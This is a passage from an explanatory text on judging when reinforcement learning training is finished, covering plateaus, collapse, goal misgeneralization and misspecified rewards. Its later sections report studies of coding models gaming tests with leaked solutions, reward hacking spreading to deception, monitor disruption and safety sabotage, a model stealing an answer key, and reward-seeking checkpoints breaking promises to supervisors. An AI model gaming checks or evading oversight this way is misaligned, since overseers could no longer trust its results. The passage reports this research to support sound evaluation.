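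The number of seeds should depend on Δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot experiment with about ten seeds to estimate the variation, then calculating the number required. For two separate groups of runs, a standard formula gives about 15.7(s/Δ)² seeds per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ at the 5% significance level, where s is the standard deviation across seeds. If s is 5 points, each algorithm needs 16 seeds to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

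Test sets can also be too small. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples rose from 36 to 500.

Training several seeds and keeping the best one creates another selection problem. Henderson and colleagues note that published results sometimes include only the top few of several runs. Suppose five runs all stall at policies with a mean of 180 and σ = 40, and each has 20 five-episode evaluations. The expected maximum of the 100 averages is about 225, and at least one would almost certainly pass the threshold of 200. Retesting the chosen network on new episodes would correct its score, but estimating what the next run will achieve requires the results of all five runs, not just the best.

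## Plateaus, late improvement and collapse

Extra test episodes and seeds reduce the random error in a reward curve, but even an error-free curve describes only the training so far. An agent can score zero for thousands of episodes and then learn quickly, or score well for millions of steps and then fail permanently. Theory predicts some of the causes, such as chattering and exponentially slow gradient ascent, and experiments have revealed several others.

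### Rewards too rare to find

Suppose an agent has to guess a four-digit code, with one guess per episode. It earns a reward of 1 if all four digits are right and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent that picks digits at random succeeds with probability 0.0001 per episode. The chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%, so a rule that stops training after 300 episodes without improvement would end about 97% of runs before the first reward. The first success takes 10,000 episodes on average, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 30,000.

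The agent learns nothing before its first reward. Until then, a policy-gradient agent's estimated gradient is zero. A Q-learning agent whose estimates start at zero also has targets of zero, so its training error is zero even though it has learned nothing. A long run of failures is only weak evidence that the agent's success rate is zero. An agent that succeeds in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. In general, n failures in a row rule out only success rates above roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence.

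The first success doesn't end the plateau. Suppose the agent uses a softmax policy with a separate score for each digit in each position, and follows the basic policy gradient with a step size of 0.1. One success raises the probability of each correct digit only from 10% to 10.9%. Later successes speed up learning as follows:

| Successes so far | Chance of success per episode | Average wait for the next success |
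|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 10,000 episodes |
| 1 | 0.014% | 7,000 episodes |
| 5 | 0.055% | 1,800 episodes |
| 10 | 0.24% | 410 episodes |
| 20 | 2.2% | 46 episodes |

The first ten successes take about 33,000 episodes on average, and the next ten take about 1,700. For most of those first 33,000 episodes, the average reward over the last 100 episodes would be exactly zero.

How long to wait therefore depends on how likely a random agent is to reach the reward by chance, which the practitioner can sometimes estimate from the task. Here that estimate would be a reason to change the task instead of waiting. If each correct digit earned a quarter of a point, 34% of random guesses would earn something, and the agent could learn from the start.

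### One skill at a time

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed how learning the part of a task where rewards are common can delay learning the part where they are rare. Its smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a reward of 1 for the action that matches the situation. The policy has one weight for each situation and a third that both share. The shared weight favours the same action in both situations, so changing it to improve performance in one harms performance in the other.

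Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations. When the agent follows the policy gradient in very small steps, J₁ changes at the rate

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂),

and J₂ changes at the same rate with the subscripts swapped. The first term is the progress that the agent makes from its own successes in that situation. It contains J₁², so it is tiny when successes are rare. The second term is the interference from the other situation.

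Suppose J₁ starts at 5% and J₂ at 30%. At first the interference term is larger than J₁'s own progress, so J₁ falls while J₂ rises. By the time J₂ reaches about 98%, J₁ is down to 1.1%, and the total reward is close to half its maximum and almost flat. J₁ will recover, but even without further interference it would improve about 18 times more slowly from 1.1% than from 5%.

Schaul and colleagues found that such plateaus need both shared parameters and data that depend on the current policy. In their simulations, which started from low performance, 20% of on-policy runs had a period when the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less. The plateaus disappeared when they gave each situation its own parameters, when a uniformly random policy collected the data, or when they trained the network on the correct answers by supervised learning. Supervised learning provides the correct answer even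 when the network would have chosen wrongly, so poor performance doesn't deprive the network of useful data.

With eight situations, most learning curves looked like staircases. The agent learned the last few skills one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. A patience rule tuned on the first plateau would have stopped the run during a later one.

Averaging several runs hides these plateaus because the runs leave them at different times, so the average rises smoothly. A patience setting chosen from a published average curve may therefore be too short for individual runs.

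There is less evidence for full-sized tasks. Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that interference causes some plateaus in Atari games, for example in Ms. Pac-Man, where the player must collect pellets, avoid ghosts and sometimes eat them. They add that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning. If the parts of a task are known, logging a separate score for each is a simple way to check for interference. Interference is likely if one score stalls while another rises, then starts to rise once the other has levelled off.

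### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Patience helps only if the network can still improve. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that long training can destroy this ability, which they call plasticity. They first trained image classifiers on a long sequence of tasks, each with two kinds of object to tell apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks trained in the standard way did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

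They then used PPO to train a simulated ant with eight joints to walk forwards. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps and ended early if the ant jumped too high. In the first experiment, the friction between the ant's feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps, so the ant had to adapt its gait. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO performed well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

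The failure also occurred when the task stayed the same. In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues kept the friction constant for 50 million steps and repeated the training 30 times. The average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant (almost never active), and the weights had grown steadily.

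Although the floor stayed the same, the ant's training data changed as its policy improved, so the network had to keep adapting, as in the sequence of image tasks.

A penalty on large weights reduced the decline, but it kept the weights so small that the ant could not commit fully to a good gait. Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones. These have random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's output. With this method and a slight weight penalty, the ant kept improving throughout the 50 million steps.

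The problem also occurs in algorithms other than PPO. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports it in DQN and Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, when the agents must keep learning as their task changes.

### Why clipping does not prevent collapse

PPO's clipping is supposed to keep each new policy close to the last one, so a sudden collapse is surprising. Moalla, Miele and colleagues studied such collapses in *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), using six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds per setting. They also varied how many passes PPO makes over each batch, because extra passes fit the network more closely to data that will soon be out of date.

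The researchers measured how varied the signals were in the policy network's last hidden layer. Their measure was the layer's feature rank, the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation across states. The rank fell in five of the six games. They trained each of the four robots with two types of unit, and the rank fell in seven of the eight combinations. Performance collapsed in three games and on three robots. The collapse came sooner with more passes, but it also happened with fewer if training went on long enough.

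Clipping fails when the rank is very low because an update for one state then strongly affects the others, and clipping restricts only what a state's own samples do. Suppose only one unit in the last layer still works, and it responds twice as strongly in state y as in state x. The policy gives a good action a probability of 0.5 in both states, and the clipping range is 0.2. Once the probability in y reaches 0.6, samples from y stop raising it. The probability in x is then 0.55, so samples from x keep changing the shared weights until x reaches 0.6 as well. By then the probability in y is 0.69, well past its limit of 0.6.

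In a full collapse, almost every unit in the last layer was inactive, and the network gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. Moalla and colleagues also found that such networks had largely lost the ability to fit new targets, so more training could not repair them. Penalising large changes in the last layer's inputs from one policy to the next prevented the collapse in the two games where they report this most clearly. Their networks were fairly small and lacked common stabilisers such as normalisation layers, so the experiments don't show how often other designs collapse.

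Saving the best checkpoint protects against these failures if the practitioner only wants to use the policy. In the constant-friction experiment, a fixed budget of 20 million steps would have ended with an ant that always failed, but with the policy saved near step 3 million, the ant would have walked. Resuming training from that checkpoint is riskier because the feature rank deteriorates well before the return falls, so the checkpoint with the highest return may already be close to collapse. Keeping several older checkpoints too, and changing the training method before resuming, is safer.

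### Good policies with bad neighbours

A policy can also fail after a single update, even when the network is otherwise healthy. In single-update tests on simulated robots, Rahn and colleagues found that policies with similar average returns after an update could differ greatly in their risk of losing at least half their return. In one pair of policies for a one-legged hopping robot, the fragile policy moved in a curved, unstable posture that was sometimes faster, while the robust one hopped upright and was sometimes slower.

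The failures were sudden. Rahn and colleagues paired successful policies with failing ones, both one update away from the same original policy. The two usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. A two-legged walker then fell, which ended the episode. A running robot, whose episodes don't end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

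Suppose two policies both average 3,000 points, but an update ruins one of them 10% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. If those risks stayed constant, the chance of at least one of the next 20 updates ruining the policy would be 88% for the first and 2% for the second. A chart of average return would not distinguish them beforehand. The risk matters if training continues, but not if the practitioner freezes the policy. Rahn and colleagues suspect that it also matters when a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot, and they advise against simply deploying the last policy of a run.

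They also tested a method for making a policy more robust. Before accepting an update, the method simulates many possible next updates, measures the resulting returns and averages the worst ones. It rejects the update if that average has fallen too far. Within 40 updates, this reduced the risk of ruin more than ordinary training did. However, the method needs many test runs, and Jabs and colleagues call this kind of direct measurement computationally expensive in high-dimensional settings.

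The training method also affects robustness. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how much random change to its weights a successful policy could tolerate before it stopped solving its task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which learn by testing randomly altered copies of the network, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the measure. Some of the sensitivity may come from the task. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, argue that in certain tasks the return is such a jagged function of the weights that it has no gradient.

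Rahn and colleagues also gradually blended the weights of two policies from the same run. The return rarely collapsed along the way, even when the policies were hundreds of thousands of updates apart, but blends of policies from different runs often failed. They conjecture that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. If so, an agent on a long plateau may have perfected an inferior gait, and a new run with another seed could help more than training for longer.

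### Predicting the rest of a language model's curve

In reinforcement learning for language models, each answer is an episode. The model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program checks the result and gives the reward. Because these runs are expensive, researchers want to use the early part of the reward curve to predict what further training would achieve.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.) After every 100 updates, they tested the model on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 answers per problem. That is 16,000 episodes per evaluation, enough to keep the random error from sampling answers below half a percentage point. They then fitted this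 S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the score at the start, C is the computation used so far and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. At C_mid the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The longest run trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the first 1,500, put the ceiling on the share of problems solved at 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the prediction closely. A power law, the usual choice for predicting how language models improve in their initial training, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the same data, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Excluding the first 5,000 hours instead lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but left the S-curve's at 0.645. The estimated ceiling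 can therefore depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the data.

The successful forecast was also easier than it may sound, because the model had already made 93% of its total gain by hour 50,000 and reached 98% by hour 100,000, based on the published values of C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70. In a second large run, with a bigger model, the fit used data up to about 90% of the gain. These tests support using a fitted curve to decide whether the last few points are worth more training, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can predict the ceiling while the curve is still steep.

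An early lead does not reliably predict which run will have the higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues compared batch sizes and fitted a curve to each run. According to the fitted curves, after about 11,000 GPU-hours the run with batches of 512 answers had made 92% of its total gain, while the run with batches of 2,048 had made only half. But the larger batch had the higher ceiling, 0.645 compared with 0.605, a difference of twice their estimated margin of error, so stopping the slower run early would have meant discarding the better method.

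The S-curve can only rise, so it can't predict a collapse. One run with GRPO, a popular method for language models that is related to PPO, became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues linked such failures to answers that exceeded the length limit. When 10% to 15% of answers were too long, performance usually deteriorated and did not recover by itself. Another method, GSPO, sometimes failed suddenly midway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-weight models but not for the larger model, which became unstable again after repeated restarts.

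Long training can also bring new abilities. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, that trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 updates. The model made large gains and found solution strategies it had not used before. ProRL used several measures to keep the run stable and the model exploring.

### Entropy and the ceiling

A run may level off because the model has stopped exploring. Entropy measures how uncertain a policy is about its next action, from zero when it is certain to a maximum when all actions are equally likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems. When they did nothing to preserve entropy, it dropped sharply at the start and then declined to almost zero. On average,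 the models made 76% of their total gain in the first 200 of 2,400 updates, and over 93% in the first 800.

They found that the score R and the entropy H closely followed the formula

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. The score reaches its ceiling, b − a, when the entropy runs out. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, the score would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 updates for one family of models and used it to predict the next 200. The average error in the final score was 0.5 percentage points for mathematics and 1.9 for programming. The formula gives the score at a particular entropy, but not how many updates the model will need to get there.

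The entropy falls because training mostly reinforces choices that the model already favours. Reinforcing a rare token that turns out well raises the entropy, but this happens less often than reinforcing a likely one, which lowers it. Cui and colleagues therefore limited the updates for the tokens that contributed most to the decline. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, their methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 percentage points for a model with 7 billion weights and 6.4 for one with 32 billion. On one hard mathematics test, the larger model's score rose from 21.8% to 36.8%. The earlier plateau was thus partly due to the training method, and the predicted ceiling applied only while that method stayed the same.

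Low entropy may also harm calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

Khatri and colleagues dispute that entropy reliably predicts performance. Their runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 answers had nearly identical entropy at every update, but the run with the larger batch did much better on separate test problems throughout. This is hard to reconcile with a formula in which the score depends only on entropy, the model and the data. Cui and colleagues themselves say the relationship may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and with off-policy data. The collapsed PPO agents are another reason not to rely on entropy alone, because their entropy was high when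 their performance was worst.

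## High reward from wrong or fragile behaviour

An agent can be unfit for use even if its training never plateaued or collapsed. Reward per episode measures how well a policy scores on one reward function, in one set of environments, against whatever opponents it met. Even when measured exactly, it doesn't show whether the agent would do as well on new levels, whether the reward function matches the designer's aim, or how badly a rare episode can go.

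### Memorised levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far a training score can overstate an agent's skill at the same game. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a numbered seed. The agent starts at the far left and earns a reward only if it reaches the coin at the far right. The episode ends when the agent gets the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 steps.

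They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Some agents practised on a fixed set of levels, and others got a new level in practically every episode. The researchers then ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes on its training levels and 10,000 on levels it had never seen. They repeated everything five times, with a small network and a larger one. The agents reached the coin in the following percentages of episodes:

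| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For the small network, ranking the runs by training score almost reverses their order on unseen levels. Accepting agents that score at least 95% in training would keep only those trained on 1,000 levels or fewer and reject the one that did best on unseen levels. Freezing the policy and running more test episodes would not help if the episodes used the training levels.

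A partial substitute for a validation set is to set some levels aside before training and test the agent on them. With 100 unseen levels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, small enough to reveal the 33-point gap in the first row. Detecting the 1.7-point gap at 16,000 levels takes thousands of test episodes.

The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them but only 68% of new ones, and the gap didn't close until the training set reached about 128,000 mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones.

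Randomness during training can help agents generalise, but it does not replace testing on unseen levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that random actions improved performance on new CoinRun levels more than standard methods such as a penalty on large weights did. But they cite earlier maze experiments in which sticky actions and random starting points often failed to prevent memorisation.

### A goal that fits only the training levels

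The coin is at the right-hand end of every standard CoinRun level, so testing on unseen levels cannot distinguish an agent that looks for the coin from one that runs to the right. To tell them apart, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on standard levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across random seeds.

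Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The agent stays capable in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal, so it earns little reward. The reward function is correct throughout, and it would have exposed the failure if the coin had been moved in some of the training levels.

The score on moved coins also needs a baseline, because an agent on its way to the end of the level often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate of accidental hits by counting how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible runs into it.

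They also examined the critic, whose estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

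The false goal doesn't have to match the reward perfectly during training. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers gave the agent levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

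More varied training can prevent the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. Agents needed more variety in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese in the upper right corner. The agents kept using the cheese's location as a cue until the region where it could appear was quite large.

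Unusual levels can also be too rare to change the average reward noticeably. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and has been moved in one training level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right and never gets the moved coin averages 9.99 points, and the 0.01-point difference is too small to affect any practical stopping rule.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes a different training objective. The regret on a level is the optimality gap on that level alone, here 0 on ordinary levels and 10 on the level with the moved coin. Training that minimises the worst-case expected regret cannot neglect that level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises the average return but not when it approximately minimises the worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust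 than average-based training, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the worst-case regret. The approach also requires someone to include levels with moved coins among the possible levels.

### A reward that misstates the aim

An agent can do what it was trained to do and still fail at the intended task if the reward function is wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players. Logging the number of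 finished races separately would have exposed the problem.

Training on a flawed reward often helps at first and does harm later. Suppose a delivery robot can work faster (x) and handle parcels more roughly (y), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward, 2x + y, counts deliveries. The true value, 2x − y, also accounts for breakages. If x and y both start at 0, the reward rises most steeply when x increases twice as fast as y. When x reaches its limit of 1, y is 0.5, the reward is 2.5 and the true value is 1.5. After that, only rougher handling can raise the reward, and as y increases to 1, the reward rises to 3 while the true value falls to 1.

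*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows geometrically why training on a proxy reward can lower the true return in a finite Markov decision process. The expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the possible frequencies form a shape with flat faces. Training that follows the steepest increase in proxy return has to turn when it reaches a face, and the true return can fall after a turn.

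This leads to a stopping rule: training can safely continue while the sum of two angles stays below 90 degrees. The first angle is between the current direction of change and the steepest direction for the reward. The second is the largest possible angle between the reward and the true aim. In the robot example, the reward and the true value are 53 degrees apart. The first stretch follows the steepest direction, so the first angle is zero and the sum is 53 degrees. After the turn, the sum is 63 + 53 = 116 degrees, and the rule stops training exactly where the true value peaks. The rule is hard to apply because the designer needs an upper limit on the second angle, and so must already know roughly how wrong the reward is.

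Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small artificial tasks, rewards and settings. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them.

### Stopping on a separate measure

Language models are often trained on a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes on too long. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, because human ratings would have cost too much. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the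 proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the formula

R = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and falls to 1.1 by the time d reaches 9. Saving the checkpoint with the highest reward would not help, because that is the last checkpoint and possibly the worst.

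The same effect also appeared without training, when the researchers generated many answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. They chose a formula for this case using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a reward model.

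The usual protection is early stopping on a separate measure:

1. Choose a measure that training does not optimise, such as fresh human ratings or hidden tests.
2. At regular intervals, score a sample of new answers on both the reward and the separate measure.
3. Save the checkpoint with the highest separate score.
4. Stop when the separate score has clearly fallen while the reward is still rising.

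The exact stopping point matters little near the peak. In the example, stopping anywhere between d = 3.5 and d = 6 gives a gold score within about 5% of the best. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising movement away from the original model. In their setting, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Their gold model also scores more consistently than people do, so a real separate measure will be noisier.

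### Programs that cheat their tests

Many recent models train on programming tasks, where automated tests determine the reward. A model can pass the tests by writing a correct program or by reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to score highly. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found copies of the solution left in their working environment. In one early training run, on one set of tasks, they used such copies in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of rewarded attempts. If every use of a copy earned a reward, the reward curve would have shown a success rate of about 29%, with about 16 percentage points coming from solving the task. The researchers removed the leaks they identified and protected the test files.

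Checking for reward hacking only early in training isn't enough. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) states that many new kinds appeared in the later stages. The model's developers improved a tool that blocks known exploits, then read individual attempts to confirm that the cheating had effectively stopped.

Reward hacking learned on one task can also spread to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a number puzzle whose tests they could cheat, then gave them ordinary programming problems. Qwen3-8B's rate of reward hacking on the new problems rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% afterwards. Across the models, 5% to 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits.

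A separate measure protects against misleadingly high reward only if it doesn't share the same weakness. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a well-known programming benchmark. The auditor, an AI model, judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Someone who used this benchmark to choose a checkpoint could have selected for skill at looking up solutions.

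Reward hacking may affect more than the score. According to Rogero, a 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training found that models that learned to hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. For a follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before. It appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving.

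### Pursuing the grader's approval

A model may also behave well only because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, this model earns the same reward as one that follows the developers' intentions, so no reward curve can distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents saying the reverse.

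Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copies broke it at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a similar change on a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. The late checkpoints also sided with the grader more than the early ones did on harmless coding style choices. The balance between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

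Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. A model trained to cheat on tests shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The results for o3 cover one training run and a limited set of tasks, and the invented documents may have influenced the models in other ways. The method is also slow for routine checks because every comparison requires training two extra copies.

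### Averages that hide rare disasters

Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points in a normal episode, but one episode in 1,000 ends in a crash and scores −200,000. Its expected return is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 200,000, or about −100. The chance that 100 evaluation episodes include no crash is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In that case every return is exactly 100, so the estimated standard error is zero and a confidence interval based on it doesn't reflect the risk of a crash. A confirmation test on another 100 episodes would usually miss the problem too, since the chance of no crash in all 200 episodes is about 82%.

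If an evaluation does include one crash, its average is −1,901, which is also far from the true mean. A more careful policy that never crashes and earns 80 points in every episode is about 180 points better on average. But the dangerous policy would score higher in about 90% of comparisons that run each policy for 100 episodes.

With 1,000 episodes, the chance of missing the crash is still 37%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000, as it does for rare successes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found this problem in a simulated humanoid they had trained to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even an evaluation as long as the whole training run would have had about a 7% chance of missing every fall.

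Their alternative is to look for failures deliberately. Earlier versions of an agent fail more often, so a second network can learn from their training records to predict which starting conditions are dangerous. The tester draws many possible starts, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid and from 1,000 to 5 for a simulated racing car.

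The tester can also use these predictions to estimate the overall failure rate. If a dangerous start comes up 50 times as often in the test as in normal use, each failure from that start counts as one fiftieth of a failure. This weighting keeps the estimate correct on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as every start that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. But poor predictions make the estimate less precise, and the search works well only if the final agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions.

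More episodes won't help if the reward function treats the disaster as minor. If the robot scored 0 for a crash instead of −200,000, its true mean reward would be 99.9. Counting crashes separately would still reveal them.

### Self-play scores

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the two players' rewards sum to zero, so identical copies that take turns going first each average zero. The reward curve therefore stays flat however much the agent improves.

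Ratings provide a more useful curve. In the common Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their games, if there are no draws. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate. If each of ten successive checkpoints beats the one before it 64% of the time, the last is rated 1,000 points above the original agent, even though the reward in self-play stayed at zero.

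The rating places players on a single scale of strength, but strength doesn't always fit on one. If three rock-paper-scissors players always pick rock, paper and scissors respectively, they get the same rating after playing one another equally often, but each always loses to one of the others.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a cycle in a far harder game. KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, is much stronger than the best human players. The researchers froze KataGo and trained an opponent solely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateur players can beat this opponent, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by getting KataGo to lose a large ring of stones.

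A policy's exploitability measures this weakness. It is the best possible opponent's average result against the policy, minus the result that opponent could get against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play holds any opponent to an average of zero. A policy that picks rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time averages zero against a copy of itself, but it loses an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per game to an opponent who always picks paper, so its exploitability is 0.25.

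Nobody can compute the best response in a game as large as Go, but any trained opponent provides a lower bound. A win rate of 97% means an average score of 0.94. If both sides play each colour equally often, perfect play would hold the opponent to zero, so KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.94 out of a possible 1. The bound says nothing about weaknesses that the opponent failed to find. Wang and colleagues first trained an opponent that won by tricking KataGo into ending games too early. Only after they had blocked that trick did a new round of training discover the attack on rings of stones. (The next section explains how best-response gaps can serve as stopping tests.)

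### When reward is still the right measure

Despite these failures, reward can in principle be the right measure. In CoinRun with unlimited levels, agents did about as well on unseen levels as in training, so the training score was a fair measure of performance on new levels. If the coin will always be at the end of the level in use, an agent that runs to the right does its job. If 200,000 points is the right penalty for a crash and the test includes enough episodes, the average return is the right basis for choosing between two robots, at least for an owner who can tolerate the occasional loss.

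Imperfect rewards are often good enough. In its account of the boat race, OpenAI made this point about rewards that replace the real goal with something easier to measure. In about four fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true return did not rise and then fall.

Reward per episode is therefore a sound basis for stopping training if the environment, reward function and test conditions match the intended use. That match has to be checked for each use, even if the policy stays the same. KataGo's results against strong players are a good guide to how it would do against a professional who plays ordinary Go, but a poor guide to how it would do on a public server, because human experts have learned the attack on rings of stones and can consistently beat the program with it.

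## Other signals that training is finished

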